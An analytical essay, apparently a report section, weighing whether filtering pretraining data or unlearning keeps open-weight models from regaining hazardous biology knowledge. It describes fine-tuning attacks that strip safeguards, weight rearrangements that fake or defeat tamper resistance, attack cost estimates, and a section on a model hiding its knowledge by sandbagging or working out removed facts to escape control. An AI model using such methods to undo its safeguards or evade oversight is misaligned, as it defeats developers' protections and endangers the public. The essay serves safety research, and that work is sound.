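### What ordinary pretraining contributes

Real language models do not receive the answer as an input, as the one-weight model does, but pretraining gives them internal signals that are useful for many tasks they were never trained to do.

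Rosati and colleagues attached a small network to a frozen language model and trained it to sort news articles into four categories. They then set one of the small network's matrices to zero, which made it give the same output for every article. When they retrained that matrix alone, the typical run passed 70 per cent accuracy after one update. This is the one-weight example on a larger scale, because the outputs had contained no information about the categories. However, the rest of the small network kept its weights from the earlier training on news articles. The experiment therefore shows that uninformative outputs do not prevent fast retraining, but it is weaker evidence about a model that never trained on the task.

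A control in another of their experiments is closer to filtering. They used BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, and measured how many updates it took to learn to tell world news from business news:

| Starting model | Updates needed |
|---|---|
| Pretrained, never trained on the news task | about 75 |
| Trained on the task, then unlearned | about 252 |
| Random weights | more than 1,000 |

The first model learned the task in less than a tenth of the time taken by the model with random weights, because general pretraining had already taught it most of what it needed. BERT's original training text may have included some news, but nobody had trained the model to do this classification, so for the purposes of filtering it learned the task from nothing.

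The unlearned model was more than three times as hard to teach as the model that had never learned the task. By the cost ratio, the capability would count as removed, and the removal as tamper-resistant. But in a single run, changing the unlearned model's weights without changing its outputs cut the number of updates needed to relearn the task from 280 to 25. The slow recovery therefore depended heavily on how the weights were arranged. The comparison is also imperfect because the model that had never learned the task was much worse at the two news categories that the unlearned model had kept.

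Rosati and colleagues give a formula for how quickly an attack can succeed. Under certain conditions, which have to hold throughout the attack, the part of the loss that training can still remove after *t* updates is at most

(1 − *ημ*)ᵗ × (its starting value),

where *η* is the step size. The number *μ* is larger when small changes to the weights have a strong effect on the outputs in the direction that lowers the loss. If *ημ* is 0.1, the attacker needs at most 44 updates to reduce this loss a hundredfold. If it is 0.001, the limit is about 4,600. The formula can show that an attack will be fast, but a developer who wants to promise resistance needs the opposite, a minimum number of updates. The paper does not supply one.

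### Re-testing the *Deep Ignorance* models

Rosati and colleagues also tested two models that O'Brien and colleagues had released, the unfiltered one and one trained with the strong filter. They fine-tuned all the weights in one pass over 1,173 of WMDP's biology questions, which took 293 updates, and tested each model on 100 other questions. They then repeated the fine-tuning and testing on versions of both models with altered weights but the same outputs. Making these versions required no training or data.

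The scores are averages over three runs, and the last column gives the median.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions (%) | Accuracy on held-out questions (%) | Updates to reach 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9 | 60.0 | 125 |
| Unfiltered, altered to learn slowly | 61.5 | 42.7 | 225 |
| Filtered | 58.5 | 45.3 | 150 |
| Filtered, altered to learn quickly | 69.3 | 54.0 | 125 |

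The altered filtered model matched the unfiltered model on the training questions, and the altered unfiltered model learned more slowly than the original filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* is an artefact of how the weights happen to represent the model, and that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance.

The results don't establish that much, because the close match is in accuracy on questions the models had trained on, which partly measures memory for the answers. On the held-out questions, the altered filtered model was still 6 points behind the unfiltered one. Both that gap and the 8.7 points the filtered model gained from the alteration are uncertain, because a score near 50 per cent on 100 questions has a standard error of about 5 points. Averaging three runs does little to reduce this error, since every run used the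 same 100 questions.

Rosati and colleagues sped up the filtered model's learning but only slowed down the unfiltered model's, so the comparison lacks an unfiltered model altered to learn quickly. An attacker can choose whichever arrangement of the weights works best, and they say that a guarantee must hold for the fastest one. If the same alteration sped up the unfiltered model as much, the original gap between the two would return.

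Before the attack, the slowed model gave the same outputs as the ordinary unfiltered model, so it could already answer many of the hazardous questions. O'Brien and colleagues measured the unfiltered model at about 53 per cent on the full set of questions before any fine-tuning. The slowed model scored 42.7 per cent after the attack, so if the two tests are comparable, the attack made it worse. An evaluator who looked only at how the models responded to fine-tuning could mistake the slowed model for a filtered one, even though none of its knowledge had been removed.

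The re-test shows that testers can't attribute a gap in relearning speed to missing information until they have tried other arrangements of the weights. It used one optimiser, one learning rate and a single pass over the questions. The paper is a preprint from October 2026, and O'Brien and colleagues do not appear to have replied publicly yet. Rosati and colleagues make their strongest claims in the introduction. Later, they limit the finding to these runs and this budget and accept that filtering can still slow an attack.

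### Why one attack took 126 steps and another 10,000

The same group had already attacked the filtered model and nine post-hoc defences in February 2026. *Deep Ignorance* had reported that the filtered model resisted attacks of up to 10,000 steps. At the highest learning rate, Rosati and colleagues raised its score on WMDP's biology questions from 41 per cent to more than 60 per cent in about 126 steps. At a third of that learning rate, it reached only 48 per cent after 510 steps.

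The biggest difference is in what the attackers trained on:

| | *Deep Ignorance* | February 2026 comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Training material | Scientific text on hazardous biology | WMDP biology questions with answers |
| Amount | 305 million tokens | 1,020 questions |
| Material per step | 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens | 6 questions |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.00001 and 0.00003 |
| Test | WMDP questions chosen to limit guessing, some without visible options | 255 other WMDP questions with four options |

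The February attack succeeded after about 756 questions. If each question and its options take up about 100 tokens, the attack used about 76,000 tokens, or about 1/4,000 of the text in the *Deep Ignorance* attack. Comparing the two attacks by number of steps therefore understates the difference between them. Either a model learns far more biology from a few hundred questions than from millions of tokens of scientific text, or much of what it learns from the questions is not biology.

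Training on WMDP questions can certainly teach a model how to guess. O'Brien and colleagues found 405 of the 1,273 questions that three other language models could all answer from the options alone. The filtered model got 49 per cent of those questions right and 35 per cent of the rest. Suppose that training taught it to answer all 405 and nothing else. Its overall score would rise from 40 to about 55 per cent without it learning any new biology. That is about three-quarters of the rise needed to reach the 60 per cent at which the February attack ended, and about the same as the altered filtered model's 54 per cent on held-out questions.

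This is only a calculation of what guessing could achieve, and one experiment by O'Brien and colleagues suggests that practice with the format helps less than that. They trained a filtered model on nearly 99,000 documents of multiple-choice questions from other subjects, after removing any flagged by their list of biological terms. Its score on the WMDP questions that are hard to guess rose by only 2 points, and so did the unfiltered model's. But the test left out the questions that can be guessed from the options, and questions from other subjects may not have WMDP's weaknesses, so the experiment can't show how much a model would gain by practising on WMDP itself. The model in the February attack may also have learned some real facts from its training questions that helped it answer the test questions.

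Learning rate may also explain part of the difference. O'Brien and colleagues used a single rate, between the one that failed in February and the one that worked. A more thorough search might have found a faster attack with the same scientific text, so their figure is an upper limit on the training the attack requires.

The February comparison also had no unfiltered version of the same model. The October re-test included one, and the effect of filtering depended on the measure. Before any alteration, the filtered model took 150 updates to reach 60 per cent on its training questions and the unfiltered model took 125, so filtering hardly slowed the attack. But on held-out questions, the filtered model finished almost 15 points below the unfiltered one.

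The *Deep Ignorance* attack is the better guide to whether an attacker could get a model that knows hazardous biology, because it used documents and a test that is harder to pass by guessing. The February result is a good reason to distrust any claim that filtering keeps a multiple-choice score low. Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would train both models on the scientific text, try several learning rates and arrangements of the weights, and score the models on questions that don't show answer options.

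### Facts have to come from the attacker

Rosati and colleagues count the training updates an attacker needs and assume that the attacker already has suitable data. If information is absent from a model's weights, there is a firmer guarantee that the attacker will need data containing it. For example, if neither the weights nor the attacker's text contains any information about someone's randomly chosen birthday, fine-tuning on that text can't teach the model the birthday, however long it runs and however the weights are arranged.

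The guarantee applies to each fact separately. To teach a model 157 unrelated birthdays, an attacker has to supply all 157. In Deeb and Roger's control models, for example, training on four groups of birthdays barely helped with a fifth. In the one-weight example, by contrast, a single training pair shows that the answer equals the input, and this rule covers every future input. Both models start with no information about the answers, but the attacker has to supply far more of it for the birthdays.

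Arbitrary facts can also take many updates to learn. In a small demonstration by Rosati and colleagues, a language model with 14 million weights memorised 128 random pairings of items with answers, which had no pattern that could have made them faster to learn. It needed 865 to 1,825 updates (54 to 114 passes through the list), depending on how its weights were arranged. The model was tiny and the learning rate low, so these figures can't be compared directly with the 75 updates for the news task.

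This is why filtering works best at keeping a model from learning facts, especially ones that appear in few documents. How well it protects depends on how hard those facts are to find elsewhere. If anyone can download the papers that contain them, filtering only delays an attacker, who has to collect the papers and train the model on them.

### Skills draw on harmless knowledge

A skill usually takes less training to teach than an equally useful list of facts, because a model can build much of it from abilities it already has. Barez and colleagues raise this problem for unlearning in fields such as cybersecurity and biology, where the same knowledge has good and bad uses and a model can combine individually harmless pieces into a harmful capability. A model that reads code well and understands how programs use memory already has much of what it needs to find a security flaw. Removing every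 such piece would also make it a poor programmer, so a filter that keeps the model useful leaves in place many of the abilities an attacker needs to teach it the skill.

DNA models learn to predict the next letter of a genome, much as language models predict the next word. *The time window before biological AI spreads* describes one called Evo 2, which trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA. Its developers left viruses that can infect human cells out of the training data, which made the model worse at predicting those viruses' genomes.

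In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight version of Evo 2 on sequences from viruses that had been left out of its original training data. They then tested it on a species held back from the fine-tuning data. Within 50 steps, which took less than an hour on one processor, the model predicted sequences from that species about as well as harmless DNA from its original training data. The researchers conclude that leaving out the viruses did not make the model tamper-resistant in this setting.

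The model had never trained on the species in the test, so it can't have memorised that species' sequence. It had probably learned general patterns of genes from other organisms, then learned from the related viruses how those patterns apply. If the facts had been unrelated, as birthdays are, training on some would not have helped with the others.

Predicting a sequence well is a long way from designing a working virus. The researchers also used a fairly loose standard of success, because they compared the model's predictions for viruses with its predictions for other DNA, not with those of a version of Evo 2 trained on viruses. Maiwald and colleagues used the stricter standard for proteins, comparing each fine-tuned model with an unfiltered one of the same size, and the largest filtered model still recovered at little cost. Karatzikos, Vasilopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding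 open-weight genomic foundation models through weight locking*, also describe the exclusion of viral genomes as easy to get around.

The filters may still have kept the viruses out. If a model that has never seen a human virus can learn to predict one in 50 steps, then an oracle can learn quickly too, and even a cost ratio of 1 would give almost no protection.

### Tendencies take only a few examples

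A tendency, such as rudeness or willingness to answer harmful questions, is even easier for an attacker to restore than a capability. A language model has been trained on both polite and rude replies and can usually write either. Fine-tuning only has to change which one it produces, much as a single update changed the one-weight model's output. Rosati and colleagues report undoing the safeguards of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with about 20 billion weights, in as few as 70 training steps, which did not have to teach the model any chemistry or biology.

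Filtering training data is poorly suited to preventing a model from quickly learning to produce abusive text, as the toxicity-filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* suggested. A developer can remove most of the abusive text from a corpus, but a model that learns to understand novels, news reports and arguments will still learn roughly what abuse looks like. An attacker then needs only a few examples to train it to produce abuse.

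Helping someone grow a virus would take facts, skill and willingness. WMDP mostly measures the facts, and O'Brien and colleagues note that real assistance may also require abilities such as using tools and interpreting images. A filtered model's low score therefore shows mainly which facts an attacker would still have to supply, not how well the model could use them. In the tests that supplied a paper's abstract with the question, the filtered models used the facts well.

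## Which attackers matter and what they can afford

To teach a filtered model the facts it lacks, an attacker needs processors, text that contains the facts and enough skill to run the training. The processors are cheap, and they are the easiest of the three to price.

### The price of one attack

O'Brien and colleagues report that their fine-tuning attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200s, which are processors that data centres use to train AI models. That makes 34 processor-hours. Jarvislabs' *NVIDIA H200 GPU Price (October 2026)* (2026), a cloud company's guide to its own rates and those of its competitors, lists an H200 at $4.59 an hour, so the attack would cost

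34 × $4.59 = $156.

The bill would be $78 at the company's spot rate of $2.29 an hour, which is for processors it can take back at short notice. At the largest cloud companies, which charge $10.00 to $10.60 an hour, it would be $340 to $360.

The attack used 305 million tokens, about 0.055 per cent of the number used in pretraining. At the same speed and price, pretraining the model would have cost about $280,000.

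The $156 covers one successful run. An attacker who had to try 25 combinations of settings would pay $3,900, and one run on a model with a hundred times as many weights would cost about $16,000 if it needed the same amount of text. But the attack used its processors inefficiently. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ in total for this run, so each processor ran at about a tenth of its rated speed. A well-tuned program might finish in a third of the time.

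Post-hoc defences failed after less than a tenth as much training as it took to overcome filtering. At the Jarvislabs rate, overcoming filtering therefore costs an attacker about $140 more per run. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their attack was small in absolute terms. They argue that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the hardware, code and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost.

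O'Brien and colleagues expect good training text to be harder to get. Their attack used WMDP's ready-made documents. They infer from what WMDP cost to develop that an attacker who had to assemble such a collection might spend tens of thousands of dollars and would need a lot of help from experts.

That estimate is rough. Part of WMDP's budget of more than $200,000 paid for test questions, which an attacker doesn't need, and many scientific papers are free to download. But detailed instructions for a weapon would be harder to find than the fairly harmless WMDP documents, and harder to check, since a novice can't easily tell whether a protocol works. O'Brien and Casper, who worked together on *Deep Ignorance*, sound less confident about this obstacle in their later review of open-weight safeguards. They and their colleagues suggest that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes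 and cost tens of dollars, and they call it unclear how much the need for data would hold an attacker back.

The cost of the fine-tuning text is a better guide than the cost of the processors to whether knowledge was removed or only suppressed, because an attacker may be able to restore suppressed knowledge without a collection of virology texts.

### Someone who downloads the weights

Many people who fine-tune open-weight models mean no harm. Rosati and colleagues separate accidental misuse from attacks by motivated people with varying skill and money. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own letters might undo a post-hoc defence without noticing. The same fine-tuning would be much less likely to give a filtered model knowledge of weapons, because the letters don't contain any. Removal works well in this case, and how much an attacker would have to spend to reverse it doesn't matter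 because there is no attacker.

A malicious hobbyist with a few hundred dollars and no collection of papers could probably restore a suppressed capability but not an absent one. Someone who already has the papers can pay for the fine-tuning, or skip it and put a paper in the prompt, since the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract.

It is less clear how well a filtered model could find the papers itself. Experts are better than other people at searching the web for answers in their field, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of language models. They know of no direct test of this in large models. If they are right, filtering would also make a model a worse research assistant, and it would hinder an attacker who relied on web search more than the results with supplied abstracts suggest.

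Only one person has to pay for an attack, because anyone who restores a capability can post the new weights online for others to use for free. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Raising the cost of an attack to $10,000 will therefore keep a capability from hobbyists only if nobody else pays that amount and shares the weights.

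### A customer of a fine-tuning service

A company that keeps its model's weights private may still let customers fine-tune the model. The customer uploads examples, the company runs the training on its own computers, and the customer can then send questions to the altered model. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have used such services to bring out harmful behaviour.

The company controls much of how this attacker can train the model. It can read the training data, limit the number of steps, choose the optimiser and close the account. The customer can't rearrange the weights to speed up learning, as Rosati and colleagues did with the filtered *Deep Ignorance* model. Any filter on the model's answers also stays in place.

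Checking a customer's fine-tuning data does little good if the company has only suppressed the capability. In the forum project on WMDP, fine-tuning on school mathematics restored most of an RMU model's biology score, and no reasonable check would reject school mathematics. If the facts are absent from the model, the customer has to upload text that contains them, which the company can look for. Removal is therefore probably more useful against this customer than against someone who holds the weights, even though someone with the weights can do far more to the model.

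The protection depends on how well the company inspects uploads. A customer may disguise harmful examples as harmless ones, and Casper and colleagues list reliably detecting them as an unsolved problem. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of filtered and unlearned models behind a fine-tuning service, so the advantage of removal here is inferred from experiments with open weights.

### An organisation that can train its own model

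Removing a capability changes little for an organisation that can pretrain a comparable model, because the organisation can leave the hazardous text in its own corpus or distil another model that still has the capability. Rosati and colleagues exclude such attackers from their analysis.

Many companies and most governments could probably afford to train an unfiltered copy of a *Deep Ignorance* model, at an estimated cost of $280,000. Fewer organisations could reproduce a leading model, which costs far more to train. Those that couldn't might instead continue training someone else's filtered model on the text that was filtered out, which would save most of the cost of pretraining.

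An organisation of this kind may also have the least use for what a filter removes. A state weapons programme, for example, can hire virologists. It might instead want a model's general ability to write code or analyse results, which filtering is designed to leave intact.

### The model itself

Removing knowledge could also protect against the AI system itself, which might work for long periods with little supervision and pursue aims that conflict with its developer's. Fabien Roger argued in 2024 that such a system would have a harder time taking control from people if it lacked certain facts.

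Some facts are almost impossible to rediscover by thinking, and Roger expects removing them to help even if nobody can follow the system's reasoning. The system could work out other facts given enough time. Removing those helps if the developer at least monitors the system's written reasoning, where working them out would probably leave a trace.

A model acting as the attacker normally can't fine-tune its own weights, but it can reason, use tools and read whatever its prompt contains. Whether a fact is in the weights at all therefore matters more than how many training steps it would take to restore it. Deeb and Roger's test for facts left in the weights fits this case better than comparing how much training models need to relearn them. Roger also expects the test to work fairly well on a model that deliberately answers badly to hide what it knows, because the test's fine-tuning would push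 the model to answer as well as it can.

A removal method can fail here by leaving clues. Roger points out that if a developer tried to remove a body of knowledge by replacing every fact with its opposite, a model might detect the pattern and recover the truth by reversing the answers. A commenter suggested that real removal might leave a gap that a little training would quickly fill. Roger replied that such a gap would give him little confidence, because a model might use the gap's shape to work out what was missing.

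Web access further weakens the case for removing public facts, since removal helps only while the system can't look them up. Facts that aren't public would be better candidates. For example, a developer might keep the details of how it monitors its models out of all training text and any files the models can read.

Roger thinks that some abilities can't be removed robustly, that this will be true of more abilities as AI systems become more powerful, and that removal would not reduce the danger from a radically superhuman system. The unlearning methods he and Deeb tested in 2024 fell short of the removal his argument depends on. He named pretraining data filtering as a possible alternative, but warned that a developer would have to get it right on the first large training run, since trials with smaller models would be an imperfect guide.

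### How developers test against a strong attacker

In August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, OpenAI published the best-known test of what a rich outsider could do with an open-weight model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) simulates an attacker who has technical skill, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. One million dollars would pay for more than 6,000 runs of the *Deep Ignorance* attack.

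OpenAI researchers started with a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b and used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of showing it text to imitate. In one round, they rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests until the model almost never refused. For biology, they also trained it to use a web browser and gave it questions from public and private datasets, including WMDP. Early trials showed the model was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them. They note that assembling some of this material probably took more expertise than a novice would have.

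The main question was whether the fine-tuned gpt-oss reached the level that OpenAI calls "High", which in biology means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser.

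Fine-tuning for cyberattacks achieved much less. Wallace and colleagues trained a model on 264 hacking puzzles, but its scores on harder puzzles rose by less than the margin of error. On simulated computer networks, neither the original model nor the fine-tuned one succeeded without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands, that the model's earlier training was already meant to correct.

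OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field. The findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

This attack was much more serious than those in most defence papers, but it did not measure removal. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology from gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved several biology datasets. To look for an effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose developers had not cut those datasets. The two did about equally well in biology. That could mean the filter removed too little to matter, and Casper and colleagues cite the result as a case of ineffective filtering.

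Wallace and colleagues did not train gpt-oss on the documents that the filter removed, which would have been the most relevant attack for a filtered model. They acknowledge that doing so might have given further gains. Reinforcement learning mostly improves how a model uses what it knows or can look up, so their result is good evidence of how much it could improve gpt-oss in 2025 but weak evidence of the cost of restoring missing knowledge.

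Casper and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developers had reported such a test before release. They also wrote that papers introducing a defence often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, while the best post-hoc defences have lasted only several hundred steps when other teams attacked them. Most tests still cover only fine-tuning, although an attacker could also prune a model, merge it with another or store its weights at lower precision. Two recent toolkits run several kinds of attack on the same model, but Casper and colleagues do not think either covers the full range.

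### Why a fixed margin shrinks

Nobody can recall released weights, so a defence has to withstand the attacks of later years as well as those its developer tried. If better methods make training *g* times cheaper each year, an attack that costs *C* today will cost

*C* / *g*ᵗ

after *t* years. Suppose, as an invented example, that an attack costs $1 million and *g* is 3. The price falls to about $111,000 after two years and $12,000 after four. The ratio between restoring the capability and teaching it to an oracle could stay at exactly 1 throughout, because both costs fall together. A perfect removal by that standard would still stop fewer attackers every year.

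Hardware prices sometimes rise, which makes attacks more expensive. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that H200 rental prices had risen by 160 per cent since January 2026. If Jarvislabs' price had followed that trend, the $156 attack would have cost about $60 at the start of the year. But such a rise would add only about $100, and an attacker can wait for prices to fall. Improvements in attack methods, such as a faster optimiser or a more useful arrangement of the weights, are permanent.

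Other models can remove the margin altogether. An attacker who wants help with virology can choose the cheapest starting point, so the price that matters is

min(*C*₁, *C*₂, …, *C*ₙ),

where each *C* is the cost of getting the capability from one of the *n* available models. If restoring it to a carefully filtered model costs $1 million and an equally able unfiltered model is free to download, the attacker pays nothing. The filtered model might be better at other things, in which case the attacker could ask the unfiltered one for the missing facts or have it write training text.

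OpenAI used this reasoning when it decided to release gpt-oss. On most of its biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before the special fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues did not give the other models the same fine-tuning, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with those models.

They also warn against judging a model only by the risk it adds. Each developer can truthfully claim that its model adds little to what is available, yet a series of such releases can still bring open-weight models to a dangerous level. They therefore recommend judging a model's absolute risk as well. Removal has the same problem. One developer's filtering achieves little if the next developer leaves the material in, and every developer who skips filtering makes it less worthwhile for the others.

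Casper and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 and 2025 that leading open-weight models are only 6 to 12 months behind closed ones. At that pace, if one developer removes a capability from its model, the public might still get it from a competing model in less than a year, unless other developers remove it too.

### Whether a finite cost is worth imposing

There is a good case for making harmful fine-tuning harder, which is the most that Casper and colleagues expect of a safeguard. Most people who might misuse a model have little money, skill or patience, and some will give up if they have to collect specialist text. Delay also helps if other people use the time to prepare. Wallace and colleagues call for investment in society's resilience to biological and cyber threats, and an extra year would help with that.

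The opposite conclusion is that protection gives false assurance if an attacker with finite resources can remove it once the weights are public. Developers know only the easiest attack they found, one skilled person can undo the protection for everyone, and the developer can't repair it afterwards. Casper and colleagues themselves doubt whether anyone can yet build in enough resistance to create a meaningful barrier. They also warn that without common tests, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that do well in evaluations.

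Whether removing dangerous knowledge reduces the danger depends largely on what the developer would have done otherwise. If it was going to release the weights anyway, removal makes some attacks harder, and the main drawback is that the model also loses some neighbouring knowledge. If it would have kept the weights private, and releases them only because a test put the cost of an attack at $1 million, removal may increase the danger. The developer gives up monitoring, account bans and the ability to withdraw the model, and the cost of an attack will probably fall.
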